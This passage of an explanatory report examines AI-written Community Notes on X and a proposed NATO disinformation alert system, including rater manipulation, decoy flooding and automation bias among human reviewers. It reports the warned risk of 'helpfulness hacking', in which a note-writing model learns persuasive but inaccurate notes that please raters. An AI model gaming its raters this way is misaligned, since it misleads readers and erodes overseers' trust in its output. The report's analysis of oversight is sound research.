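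The quota exists because volunteers supply the ratings. If they give 10,000 ratings a day and a note needs ten, they can approve at most 1,000 notes a day. If writers propose 2,000 notes a day and the ratings are spread evenly, each note gets five and X shows none of them. In June 2026, 54 percent of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings.

### Spending fewer ratings

The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which SpaceXAI runs under the same quotas and access rules that apply to outside developers. Most of its design is meant to avoid wasting raters' time.

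1. A model predicts whether a post is likely to earn a helpful note, based on its content, author and engagement. In the larger feeds, the system discards posts with poor prospects.
2. The remaining posts go into queues. The software serves the smallest feeds and the best prospects first, and within each queue it takes the newest post first. A backlog therefore delays the least promising posts most.
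3. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes, or decline if the post isn't misleading or they cannot find good sources.
4. Further models act as filters. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, one compares it with recent successes and failures, and one checks screenshots of the sources when the post contains an image or video.
5. After submission, the software checks the ratings every 60 seconds. It deletes a note that is likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

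If the software checked a post within 45 minutes of its publication, it can check the post again later, when users may have suggested sources. It can also propose a revised note one hour and three hours after an unsuccessful one.

Over 28 days in June 2026, 682,889 posts entered the largest feed, and the prediction model kept 116,649 of them. The software drafted notes for 76,787, the filters let through notes on 8,981, and raters found notes on 946 of those posts helpful. People had to consider notes on only about one post in 76. The selection also discards posts that deserve a note. The largest feed included 73 percent of the posts on which people had written a helpful note, but only 56 percent remained after the prediction model.

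Deletion can save many ratings too. Suppose a writer submits 1,000 notes, 900 of which will fail, and each would otherwise get ten ratings. If the software deletes 600 of the failures after four ratings, it saves 3,600 ratings, enough for 360 other notes to get ten each. Some of the deleted notes might have recovered. Deletion still counts against the writer's quota, so the software is still penalized for submitting weak notes.

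In June, the Community Writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of the notes that X showed, while using 22 percent of the ratings. It used about a quarter as many ratings per note shown as all other writers combined. This is probably partly because the software avoids posts where it predicts that raters will disagree or lose interest. People who write about such posts will use more ratings per note shown, but their notes may be needed more.

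A system can also waste ratings by asking too much of people. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. Revision improved the notes on average, but only 1.8 percent became helpful enough to show, compared with 14.1 percent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 percent of those written by people alone. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer. Only 41 percent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so each revision needed many new raters. Still, about three quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other proposed note, and many of these posts may have been difficult cases.

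### An independent test

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and they compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful and shown | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
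| Median time to helpful status | 7.38 hours | 5.90 hours |

In the raw results, the AI writer was less successful and slower than people, although the difference in time could be due to chance. The AI writer had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note as soon as they noticed a problem. When a post had both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

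Li and Bakker tried to correct for the AI notes' late start in two ways. When they compared only notes written within an hour of each other, the success rates were nearly equal, at 21.6 percent for AI and 22.8 percent for people, though this comparison used only 12 percent of the AI notes. They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes then scored slightly higher. Raters across the political spectrum gave the AI notes better ratings on average, especially raters near the centre. The AI notes therefore seem at least as acceptable as human ones, and their lower success rate mostly reflects their late start.

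De and colleagues found a higher success rate for AI notes, but they compared all notes of each kind, and people can write on any post, including obscure ones that attract few raters. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

The Community Writer avoids much of the late start because it has earned access to the largest feed. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60 percent of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. It was ahead of other AI writers on 95 percent of the posts where they also proposed notes. An independent developer who starts with the smallest feed gets the typical post about ten hours after it appeared. Rating takes another six hours, so the total delay is about 16 hours, no better than before AI writers existed.

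### How much the total delay has fallen

Proposing a note first does not guarantee that it is shown sooner. Miller and colleagues do not report the time from a post to the display of its note, so their figures allow only a rough estimate. The typical post enters the largest feed after 3.1 hours. If writing takes a few minutes and rating still takes about six hours, a note would appear after about nine hours instead of 15. That difference would matter because, in Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes that came within 12 hours prevented about twice as large a share of reposts as notes that came between 12 and 23 hours.

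But in June, about 70 percent of the Community Writer's helpful notes were on posts from the three smaller feeds, where the typical post was already nine or ten hours old when it arrived. Adding six hours for rating again gives a total of about 15 or 16 hours. This estimate may be too high, because posts that earn a helpful note probably attract requests faster than the typical post in their feed. Even so, the published figures do not show that the usual delay has fallen by much.

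The evidence that X now shows more notes is better. The daily number of helpful notes rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, no human had proposed a note for 42 percent of the posts with a helpful note. Readers of those posts may benefit even from a note that takes 15 hours, if the alternative was no note.

AI writing may be replacing some human work, although Miller and colleagues describe it as an addition. If the Community Writer still had its 52 percent share in September, all other writers together would have produced about 89 helpful notes for every 100 that X showed a year earlier. People may be writing less because the machine often writes a note first, or for unrelated reasons. Li, De and colleagues had warned that human writers might lose motivation, which would matter because people can write about breaking news and local subjects that a model does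 not handle well.

Once software writes notes within minutes, publishing them sooner depends on finding raters faster. X already prioritizes notes by its most successful writers when it notifies contributors. Slaughter and colleagues mention that X now also attaches an existing note automatically to other posts with the same image or link, so those posts don't have to wait for a new note to be written and rated. Extending this to posts that make a similar claim in different words would save more time, but a note that corrects one post could be wrong or unnecessary on another.

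The approval rule itself could also be changed. *Needs More Ratings* (November 2026) focuses on getting good notes shown instead of generating more of them. It cites an earlier finding that 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never had one shown. A looser rule would get notes shown on some of these posts, but it would also let through more bad notes. It would save time by giving people less chance to object.

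### Whether raters can check the notes

Human approval protects readers only if raters notice when a note is wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 634 human-written health notes that raters had found helpful. A language model classified 11 percent as citing irrelevant evidence and another 14 percent as misrepresenting their sources. Two experts examined the 89 notes in the second group and found unsupported claims, misread sources and overgeneralisation.

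Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over accuracy. They did not measure the effect of fluency separately, so their results are better evidence that raters do not always check the sources. Miller and colleagues cite a study that seems more reassuring, in which 97 percent of notes about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Both findings can be true, because a note can correctly say that a vaccine rumour is false and still link to a page that never mentions the rumour. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of heart damage in 90 percent of vaccinated people. The note cited a page from the association about heart disease that did not mention the vaccines.

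A weak citation is more worrying when a machine wrote the note. People who write from personal knowledge may choose a poor link afterwards, but a language model can invent a convincing claim and find a source that appears to support it. Li, De and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained to please raters learns to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. The warning applies directly to the Community Writer, because SpaceXAI trained one of its two models on what people had previously found helpful.

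Raters in Li and Bakker's test were more likely to say that the AI notes had good sources than that the human notes did, and the AI notes' sources came from outlets with better reputations. They marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often, but nobody knows how many raters opened the links. The Community Writer's filters provide another check on sources, but the model that predicts helpfulness is a version of Grok, like the models that write the notes, and may share their mistakes. Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings and do not report how many of the notes were accurate. Specialists could estimate this by checking the sources of a random sample of the notes that X showed.

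Raters seem better placed to judge whether a post needs a correction. In Li and Bakker's test, raters marked the note as not needed in 37 percent of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26 percent for human notes on the same posts. The software often took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally. A rater who understands the joke can reject such a note in seconds, whereas checking a medical source may take several minutes and some training. Quick approval is therefore more trustworthy as a sign that a note is needed than as a sign that its sources are sound. Raters may also trust a confidently worded AI note too readily.

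### Coordinated raters

The bridging algorithm makes it hard for one political side to publish notes alone, but it also gives each side something close to a veto. Note B in the earlier example had an average of 0.8 from 90 raters on the left and 10 on the right, and a helpfulness score of 0.3. If 30 accounts with a history of ordinary right-leaning ratings all mark it "not helpful", the average from the right falls to 0.2. The algorithm then gives the note a left-wing slant and a score of zero, although most of the 130 raters like it.

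*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested this more thoroughly with over 15,000 simulated sets of ratings. Coordinated raters could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted while hardly affecting others, which would make the attack difficult to spot from overall results. In the worst cases, most of the notes the algorithm showed were unhelpful. Like the algorithm, the simulations represent each person's bias by a single number, so they may miss ways real raters would resist or make matters worse. Manipulation is also a practical concern, because Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists the outlet's investigation into a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes.

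Early deletion could make notes easier to suppress. The Community Writer can withdraw a note after three or four ratings, before the normal algorithm would produce a result. Its deletion model counts ratings separately for three groups of viewpoints, so a few hostile ratings from one side should have less effect than the same number from all sides. Miller and colleagues do not report how the model performs against organised attackers, who could watch for new notes and try to rate them first.

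The operator of an influence campaign would often only need to delay a note. If a false post gets most of its reposts in the first few hours, keeping its note at "needs more ratings" until the next day is nearly as effective as keeping the note from ever appearing. Ordinary political disagreement can have the same result without any coordination. One report cited by Mohammadi and colleagues found that X never showed 74 percent of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. Requiring agreement across the political divide works worst on the most divisive subjects, which are also the ones a hostile state is likely to choose.

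DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Raters can reject any note these writers propose, but they only judge notes that have been written. If the company's software consistently produced no notes on certain claims, the gap would be hard to see even if every approved note were accurate. Outsiders can at least look for such gaps, because SpaceXAI has published the Community Writer's code and X publishes the notes and ratings. People and independent software can also fill them, although an independent writer without access to the largest feed will usually start hours later.

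## What a hurried reviewer can still contribute

Raters on X judge one note at a time. Kosack and Krüger of the German Aerospace Center have proposed a system for NATO in which experts would judge whole campaigns, quickly enough for a warning to be useful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, their paper for NATO's Science and Technology Organization, calls it a Disinformation Monitoring and Alert System, which nobody has built.

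### The proposed alert system

The workflow has six steps:

1. **Flagging.** Fake-news detectors and web crawlers tag suspicious articles, posts, images and videos on chosen subjects, such as an election or a war. At this stage the software ignores who is behind an item and whether anyone organised it.
2. **Background data.** Software collects usernames, locations, posting times and other data about the tagged items.
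3. **Pattern recognition.** Software looks for combinations of topic, timing, new accounts, links between accounts and possible ties to a hostile government. An expert can point it at a neglected region or subject and restart the process.
4. **Decision.** An expert decides whether the pattern is a real campaign.
5. **No alert.** If it isn't, the workflow starts again.
6. **Alert.** If it is, the alert goes out automatically, and authorities outside the system choose a response.

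The first two steps involve more material than people can review. Suppose the software tags 4,000 posts in the week before an election and groups some of them into three suspected campaigns. Spending two minutes on each post would take 133 hours, but spending two hours on each suspected campaign would take six. The expert can also see how the accounts act together, which a single post does not show.

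Kosack and Krüger involve an expert in pattern recognition as well as in the decision because the software will have blind spots. Its designers will naturally tune it to known adversaries, so it is more likely to miss a campaign from an unexpected country. It is also trained on past data, so it may misinterpret a sudden event such as the death of a political leader. An expert who follows the news can redirect it the same day.

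They also say the first two steps can run without people and without risking security, which seems too optimistic. The first step looks for falsehoods, so the software would not tag a campaign built on true stories, and the expert would never see it. Pointing the software at another country would not help if it looked only for fakes there too.

The design is meant to provide meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons that has no agreed definition. The word "meaningful" implies that formal power over a system is not enough if the person lacks the competence, information or mental capacity to use it. Kosack and Krüger therefore want operators with long experience of international relations, daily briefings, and detailed knowledge of the system's weaknesses. Few people meet all these requirements, so the system would probably have few reviewers.

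### The argument from decoys

People usually defend human control on grounds of safety, accountability or morality. Kosack and Krüger argue that it also makes the system harder to attack. Their argument has three premises:

1. An opponent can trigger false alerts with cheap decoys.
2. An expert can tell a decoy from a real campaign.
3. The expert has time to do so.

A decoy is a fake campaign that has the features the software looks for but does not try to persuade anyone. If decoys set off enough false alerts, the authorities stop trusting the system, and a real campaign can go ahead unnoticed.

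The first premise is plausible, because a decoy needs no convincing story and generative AI can produce the posts. Some of the features a decoy has to imitate, such as frequent interaction between accounts, hardly change from one campaign to the next. The opponent does have to guess what the software looks for, which is easier if governments publish their alerts. No one has tried this attack on a system like the one proposed, so the money and effort it would take are unknown.

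Good evidence shows that false alarms wear people down. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects figures from other fields. In a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, teams that defend computer networks received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 percent of them, and reported that 83 percent were false. In hospitals, 85 to 99.4 percent of alarms are invalid, and staff who hear many false alarms respond more slowly to real ones. Analysts and nurses reasonably learn to ignore the types of alert that are nearly always harmless, but they may then miss a real one.

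An expert reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose an expert confirms 90 percent of real campaigns and is fooled by 5 percent of decoys. In a month with 10 real campaigns and 10 decoys, the system issues an average of 9 correct alerts and 0.5 false ones. If the opponent makes 190 decoys instead, the averages are 9 correct alerts and 9.5 false ones. More than half of the alerts are then wrong, even though the expert's error rates have not changed.

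### Operation Overload

The other two premises can be checked against Operation Overload, a real attempt to flood reviewers. This Russian influence operation, also known as Matryoshka or Storm-1679, sends fabricated videos, images and articles to fact-checkers and journalists and asks them to verify the material. The Finnish organisation CheckFirst and its partner Reset Tech named it Overload.

For *Operation Overload* (2024), Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues collected 221 emails from 20 organisations, the oldest from August 2023. They also found fake accounts on X that had contacted more than 800 organisations. The email senders used Gmail accounts, posed as concerned citizens and wrote subject lines such as "Please check". The emails arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped for Western bank holidays. The operators posted each false story in several formats and places so that fact-checkers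 would think it was spreading on its own.

The operation seems to have aimed to keep fact-checkers busy, so that they responded late to more important falsehoods, and to gain publicity, since a published correction still spreads the false story. When a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails, the sender asked whether the outlet's work could be "seen by as many people as possible".

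*Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024*, a follow-up by Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster (2024), describes a list of 245 addresses that the operators sent emails to. It estimates that they sent 71,000 emails between January and September 2024, with a surge during the Paris Olympics. The estimate is the number of emails CheckFirst received multiplied by the number of addresses, so it assumes that every address received every email. That would be about 290 emails per address, or eight a week.

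The operation continued after these reports. The summary of a third report, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, counts more than 700 further emails and nearly 600 fakes since September 2024, many of them made or altered with AI. Smirnova and Meyer (2026), in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, found 141 videos about German state and local elections in the 60 days to 28 August 2026. The videos made false accusations, including murder and corruption, against 53 politicians. In November, The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reported that the network was telling Spaniards that elections could not improve their situation. Euronews' *Matryoshka disinformation campaign takes aim at Spain's election* (2026) also covered the campaign five days before the vote.

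### Whether an expert can recognise a decoy

Kosack and Krüger expect an expert to recognise a decoy by its lack of care, because a decoy only has to trigger the alert, while a real campaign has to be plausible. By this test, an expert would call much of Operation Overload's material a decoy, although the operators wanted people to see it. One of its videos, with an Al Jazeera logo, claimed that a Ukrainian refugee had burned down a DNA testing centre because his results showed he was only 8 percent Ukrainian. Other videos were made so hastily that the watermark of a free video editor was still visible.

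A crude fake can also succeed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) identified 135 pieces of the operation's content in early 2025. Most attracted little attention, but a video claiming that the US aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine reached millions of people after accounts outside the network reposted it. An ISD researcher said one success in a hundred would be enough for the operators. An expert who dismissed all the crude videos would have been right about nearly all of them but would have missed the USAID video.

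Fact-checkers learned to recognise the operation. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* interviewed three who had received the emails in Southeast Europe. A Croatian fact-checker first took them for genuine inquiries, but became suspicious when strange attachments and links to Telegram groups appeared. A Serbian fact-checker called them "a pretty stereotypical bot job" and noticed that they were always in English, full of links, and used words like "scandal" and "shock".

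This supports a weaker version of the second premise. Experts can often tell that many items come from one source, but they can't reliably tell whether that source hopes to persuade the public or only to waste the experts' time. Each Overload fake could do both.

It may be more useful to ask how many real people a campaign is reaching. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) similarly advises researchers to report on the operation only if it gains notable genuine engagement, changes tactics, or reveals patterns that would help people detect it. Software can measure engagement quickly, although it must exclude bots. But engagement appears only after people have seen the material, and the alert system is supposed to warn before then.

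### Whether the expert has time

Nobody has shown that Operation Overload delayed the work of fact-checkers. Atanasova and colleagues set out to assess how much time and resources it took up, but they counted articles. They found about 250 articles by fact-checkers and news outlets on a sample of some 50 fakes, or about five per fake. This shows that people spent time on the fakes and often repeated each other's work, but not how many hours they spent or whether this delayed other corrections. Some of the repetition was useful, because a Ukrainian article and a French one have different readers. A better test would be whether fact-checkers took longer over unrelated claims during the Olympic surge.

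The fact-checkers' accounts suggest that the burden was small. Darvin Murić, who works for a Montenegrin fact-checking organisation, told SEE Check that "every wasted minute could have been spent much more productively", but the emails did not disrupt the newsroom as a whole. The burden shrank as organisations warned each other and learned to ignore the emails. People who had already lost patience with the campaign may have understated the early burden, and three organisations are too few to represent hundreds.

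The time needed to handle these emails depends mostly on how soon someone recognises that an email can be discarded. If a fact-checker receives 290 of them over eight months and takes two minutes to recognise and discard each one, they take less than 10 hours in total. If each one requires a three-hour investigation, they take 870 hours, about half of one person's working year.

Software and platforms may also have handled some of the large volume of posts. ISD found that X removed 73 percent of a sample of the operation's posts in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 20 percent in the first. TikTok and Bluesky removed more than 90 percent. ISD suggests that the operation may have become predictable enough for automated moderation to catch. One of its bot networks, for example, made all its reposts of a given post within the same minute.

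The alert system could face a harder version of this attack. Fact-checkers in many countries received nearly identical emails and could warn each other. A NATO team might have only a few qualified experts, and they could face decoys designed to differ from one another. Reviewing the 200 suspected campaigns a month mentioned earlier, at two hours each, would take 400 hours. One expert with 160 working hours a month could spend only 48 minutes on each campaign, or examine 80 properly and leave 120 unexamined.

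Requiring an expert to approve alerts also changes what decoys can achieve. Decoys that would cause false alerts in a fully automated system now delay real ones, because a real campaign stuck behind them produces no alert until the expert reaches it. An opponent who only wants a few days' head start may prefer that. The third premise is therefore the weakest, and it gets weaker the more the opponent believes that the system works.

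Grouping decoys would help, as it helped the fact-checkers. Smirnova and Meyer could attribute all 141 German videos to one operation with high probability, so an expert could have treated them as one case. CheckFirst likewise advises journalists to describe the whole campaign when they report on one of its fakes. But if an expert learns to dismiss everything that looks familiar, an opponent can hide something more serious among the decoys. The Serbian fact-checker warned that, after months of harmless emails, one might carry spyware.

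### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

An expert who has only 48 minutes for a two-hour job may start approving whatever the software suggests. Kosack and Krüger distinguish two ways this can happen. Rubber-stamping is approving a system's output without examining it, which they attribute to lack of time. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence, including one's own experience. It comes from misplaced trust and can affect even someone who has plenty of time.

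More time should therefore reduce rubber-stamping but may do little for automation bias. An operator who knows where the software fails is less prone to automation bias, but may still approve its output unread when 200 cases are waiting. Rubber-stamping and automation bias can also reinforce each other. Conklin and colleagues cite research showing that people become more complacent about reliable automation when they have several tasks to do, and when its reliability stays constant.

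The evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on tools comes mainly from work other than content screening. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies of this effect and uses the effect to test a new measure of reliance. Twenty people had one hour to build a web application with AI tools, and another twenty had four hours. Because the test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, it adds little independent evidence of the effect.

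### An experiment with security analysts

The most relevant experiment is Microsoft's trial of one of its own products, an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts each classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless, and their pay depended on both speed and accuracy. One group saw the agent's verdict and reasons. A second group saw neither but received the emails in the order the agent had chosen. A third, the control group, received them in random order with no help from the agent.

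The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email with a fake "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a fake "malicious" verdict. Bono also told the group with access to the verdicts that about 80 percent of the "malicious" verdicts and 95 percent of the "harmless" ones were correct.

| Agent's verdict | Same answer from analysts who saw the verdict | Same answer from the control group |
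|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the attack almost three times as often as the control group. Both groups had the same incentive to hurry, so time pressure alone cannot explain the difference.

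The advice still made analysts more accurate overall. If the agent called 1,000 emails harmless and 50 of them were malicious, then at the rates in the table, analysts would catch about 42 of the 50 without seeing the verdict but only 27 after seeing it. Seeing the verdict would also reduce their false alarms from about 330 to about 130. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm.

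Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the "malicious" verdicts. They spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails than the control group did, and when the agent wrongly flagged an email as malicious, they agreed about as often as the control group made the same mistake unaided. That seems right, but it is not very reassuring, because analysts in both groups got about half of those emails wrong, and care does not help much if reviewers can't tell malicious emails from harmless ones.

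The product closes emails that the agent considers harmless without showing them to analysts. Bono supports this because analysts who see the verdict usually agree with it. With this arrangement, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, or about three times as many under less favourable assumptions. Most of the gain came from not reading the harmless emails. But in the same data, analysts who hadn't seen the verdict were good at finding attacks the agent had missed. Microsoft could give analysts a small random sample of the closed emails with the verdicts hidden and still keep most of the time savings.

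### Rare targets

The order of the emails may also explain some of the missed attacks. One in five of the control group's emails was malicious. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were given the five emails it had called malicious first, then twenty it had called harmless, only one of which was an attack. The second group had the same order without the verdicts, so its misses would show how much the order mattered, but Bono's main results do not include them.

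People miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment published in Nature in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and they expect to find nothing.

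People may miss rare targets partly because they answer too quickly out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that this effect nearly disappeared in a simpler task when people could correct their last answer. In later studies with images more like luggage, people still missed many rare targets. An "undo" button is therefore an easy precaution, but it doesn't fully solve the problem.

Judging a suspected campaign is different from finding a wrench in a picture, so these percentages may not apply to the NATO proposal. Decoys use up the expert's time and, if the effect carries over, also make the expert more likely to miss a real campaign, because real campaigns become a smaller share of the cases. In the earlier example, 190 decoys reduced that share from a half to a twentieth. If the expert's detection rate then fell from 90 to 75 percent, the system would miss one or two more of the ten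 campaigns, even if the expert had time to look at every case.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

If seeing a verdict biases people, software could show them something else. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people who had to report illegal posts and choose the section of German criminal law that applied. One group got no help, another saw a single suggested section with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several sections. Each person with AI help saw one illegal post with correct advice and one with wrong advice.

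People who saw arguments on both sides chose the right section more often when the AI was wrong than people who saw one suggestion, but the single suggestion led to faster decisions when the AI was right. The single suggestion did not improve the reasons people gave in their reports and sometimes made them worse. The participants were ordinary users, so professional moderators might be harder to mislead, or easier to mislead after seeing thousands of correct suggestions.

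Software can also collect the facts without presenting arguments. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security centre, where analysts had been gathering the same kinds of evidence from several systems for every alert. The assistant gathered the evidence and drafted the report, and the analyst made the decision. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months of the study. This division of labour is close to the one in the NATO proposal, and it saves time on the part of the job that needs the least judgement. But a drafted report can steer the analyst if it reads as though the decision has already been made.

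For a suspected campaign, the software could show both the best evidence that the accounts are working together and the best innocent explanation. This would have been useful during the Paris bedbug panic. Operation Overload used "Bedbug news" as one of its subject lines, and an expert would have needed to separate the operation's posts from those of people who had been bitten.

### Checks on the reviewer, and what they cost

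The most direct way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention is to give them cases with known answers. Airport scanners do this by adding images of weapons to pictures of real luggage, and Bono's planted mistakes worked the same way. The test cases should include both false accusations and wrongly cleared attacks, because a reviewer who catches the first may still miss the second. Test cases also make targets less rare, which may keep reviewers more alert.

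The time needed to test a reviewer depends on how long each case takes. A reviewer who catches all of 30 planted errors probably misses fewer than 10 percent of such errors, by the statistical rule of three. Thirty tests take three hours at 6 minutes per post, but 60 hours at two hours per suspected campaign, so a NATO team could test its experts only occasionally. Even short tests can cause long delays if the team is already close to capacity.

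Another remedy is to have reviewers record a first judgement before they see the machine's. They then have to explain any disagreement instead of drifting towards the machine's answer. If advice normally shortens a review from 6 minutes to 4, recording a first judgement for every item gives up most of the time saved. Doing so for a random tenth raises the average only to about 4.2 minutes. Following up disagreements adds to this time. In the example of 1,000 cleared emails, independent analysts would disagree with the agent about 375 times and be right in about 42 of those cases, so about eight out of nine second looks would find nothing wrong.

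Another problem with the proposed alert system is that an expert who receives a case knows the software found it suspicious, even if the score is hidden. The system would have to mix in some groups of accounts that it had not flagged, which would take more of the expert's time but also help to reveal blind spots.

Designers call features like this cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before accepting an answer. Some work better than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people who used AI for writing. It measured both overreliance (missing errors in the AI's output) and underreliance (doubting output that was correct), which matters because a feature that only makes people more suspicious would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Some of the differences in overreliance between features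 were not statistically significant.

A workload cap addresses the lack of time directly by limiting the number of cases per reviewer, but some cases will then exceed the cap. If an expert can examine four suspected campaigns a day and twenty arrive, the system has to hold the other sixteen, drop them or send them on without approval. Under the NATO proposal, those sixteen would produce no alert. A compromise would be to tell other analysts about the unreviewed cases, labelled as unconfirmed, and issue official alerts only for confirmed ones.

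Conklin and colleagues propose a cap that changes with the reviewer's situation. Their example is a submarine sailor who must watch for cyberattacks while doing other work. The system would estimate how busy the sailor is from data such as the vessel's depth and the number of ships nearby. At busy times it would pass on only the most important alerts, and it might ask the sailor to check one doubtful step instead of a whole explanation. The proposal leaves out some signals that an attacker could influence, which is a sensible precaution against attackers creating work to suppress alerts.

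The submarine system would also record every alert it handled alone, and would occasionally make the sailor review one it could have handled, because the sailor might otherwise get used to approving whatever came through. Conklin and colleagues have not tested the design, and they describe its main assumption, that such data can predict how well people review, as a hypothesis.

### How to read the overruling rate

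Organisations can also track how often reviewers overrule the system. This takes no extra time, since the system already records each decision. But the rate is easy to misread because it depends on the system's error rate e, the share c of its errors that reviewers catch, and the share f of its correct decisions that they wrongly reverse.

overruling rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The first two rows of the table are invented. The third comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which people received advice from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time.

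| | System's errors (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct decisions reversed (f) | Overruling rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Poor system, idle reviewers | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 25% | 39% | 28% | 30.5% | 36% |

The first two organisations would report the same overruling rate, although the second makes twenty times as many mistakes. A low rate can mean either that the system is good or that nobody is really checking it.

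A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either. In the experiment, people overruled the AI more often than it was wrong. About two thirds of their reversals rejected correct advice, and they would have done better to accept every recommendation. More detailed advice and explanations made them follow the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors.

To tell these cases apart, an organisation needs an independent estimate of e from specialists who judge a random sample without seeing the system's decisions. It can estimate c by planting errors. In the second row, specialists would find the system wrong 10 percent of the time, and reviewers would miss four out of five planted errors.

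The same data can help separate rubber-stamping from automation bias. If reviewers catch planted errors on quiet days but miss them when the queue is long, they probably lack time, and a cap on their workload or more staff should help. If they miss them just as often on quiet days, more time alone is unlikely to help. They may trust the system too much, or the errors may be too hard to see. Giving reviewers some of the same cases without the machine's verdict would show which, because they should catch more of the errors only if trust was the problem.
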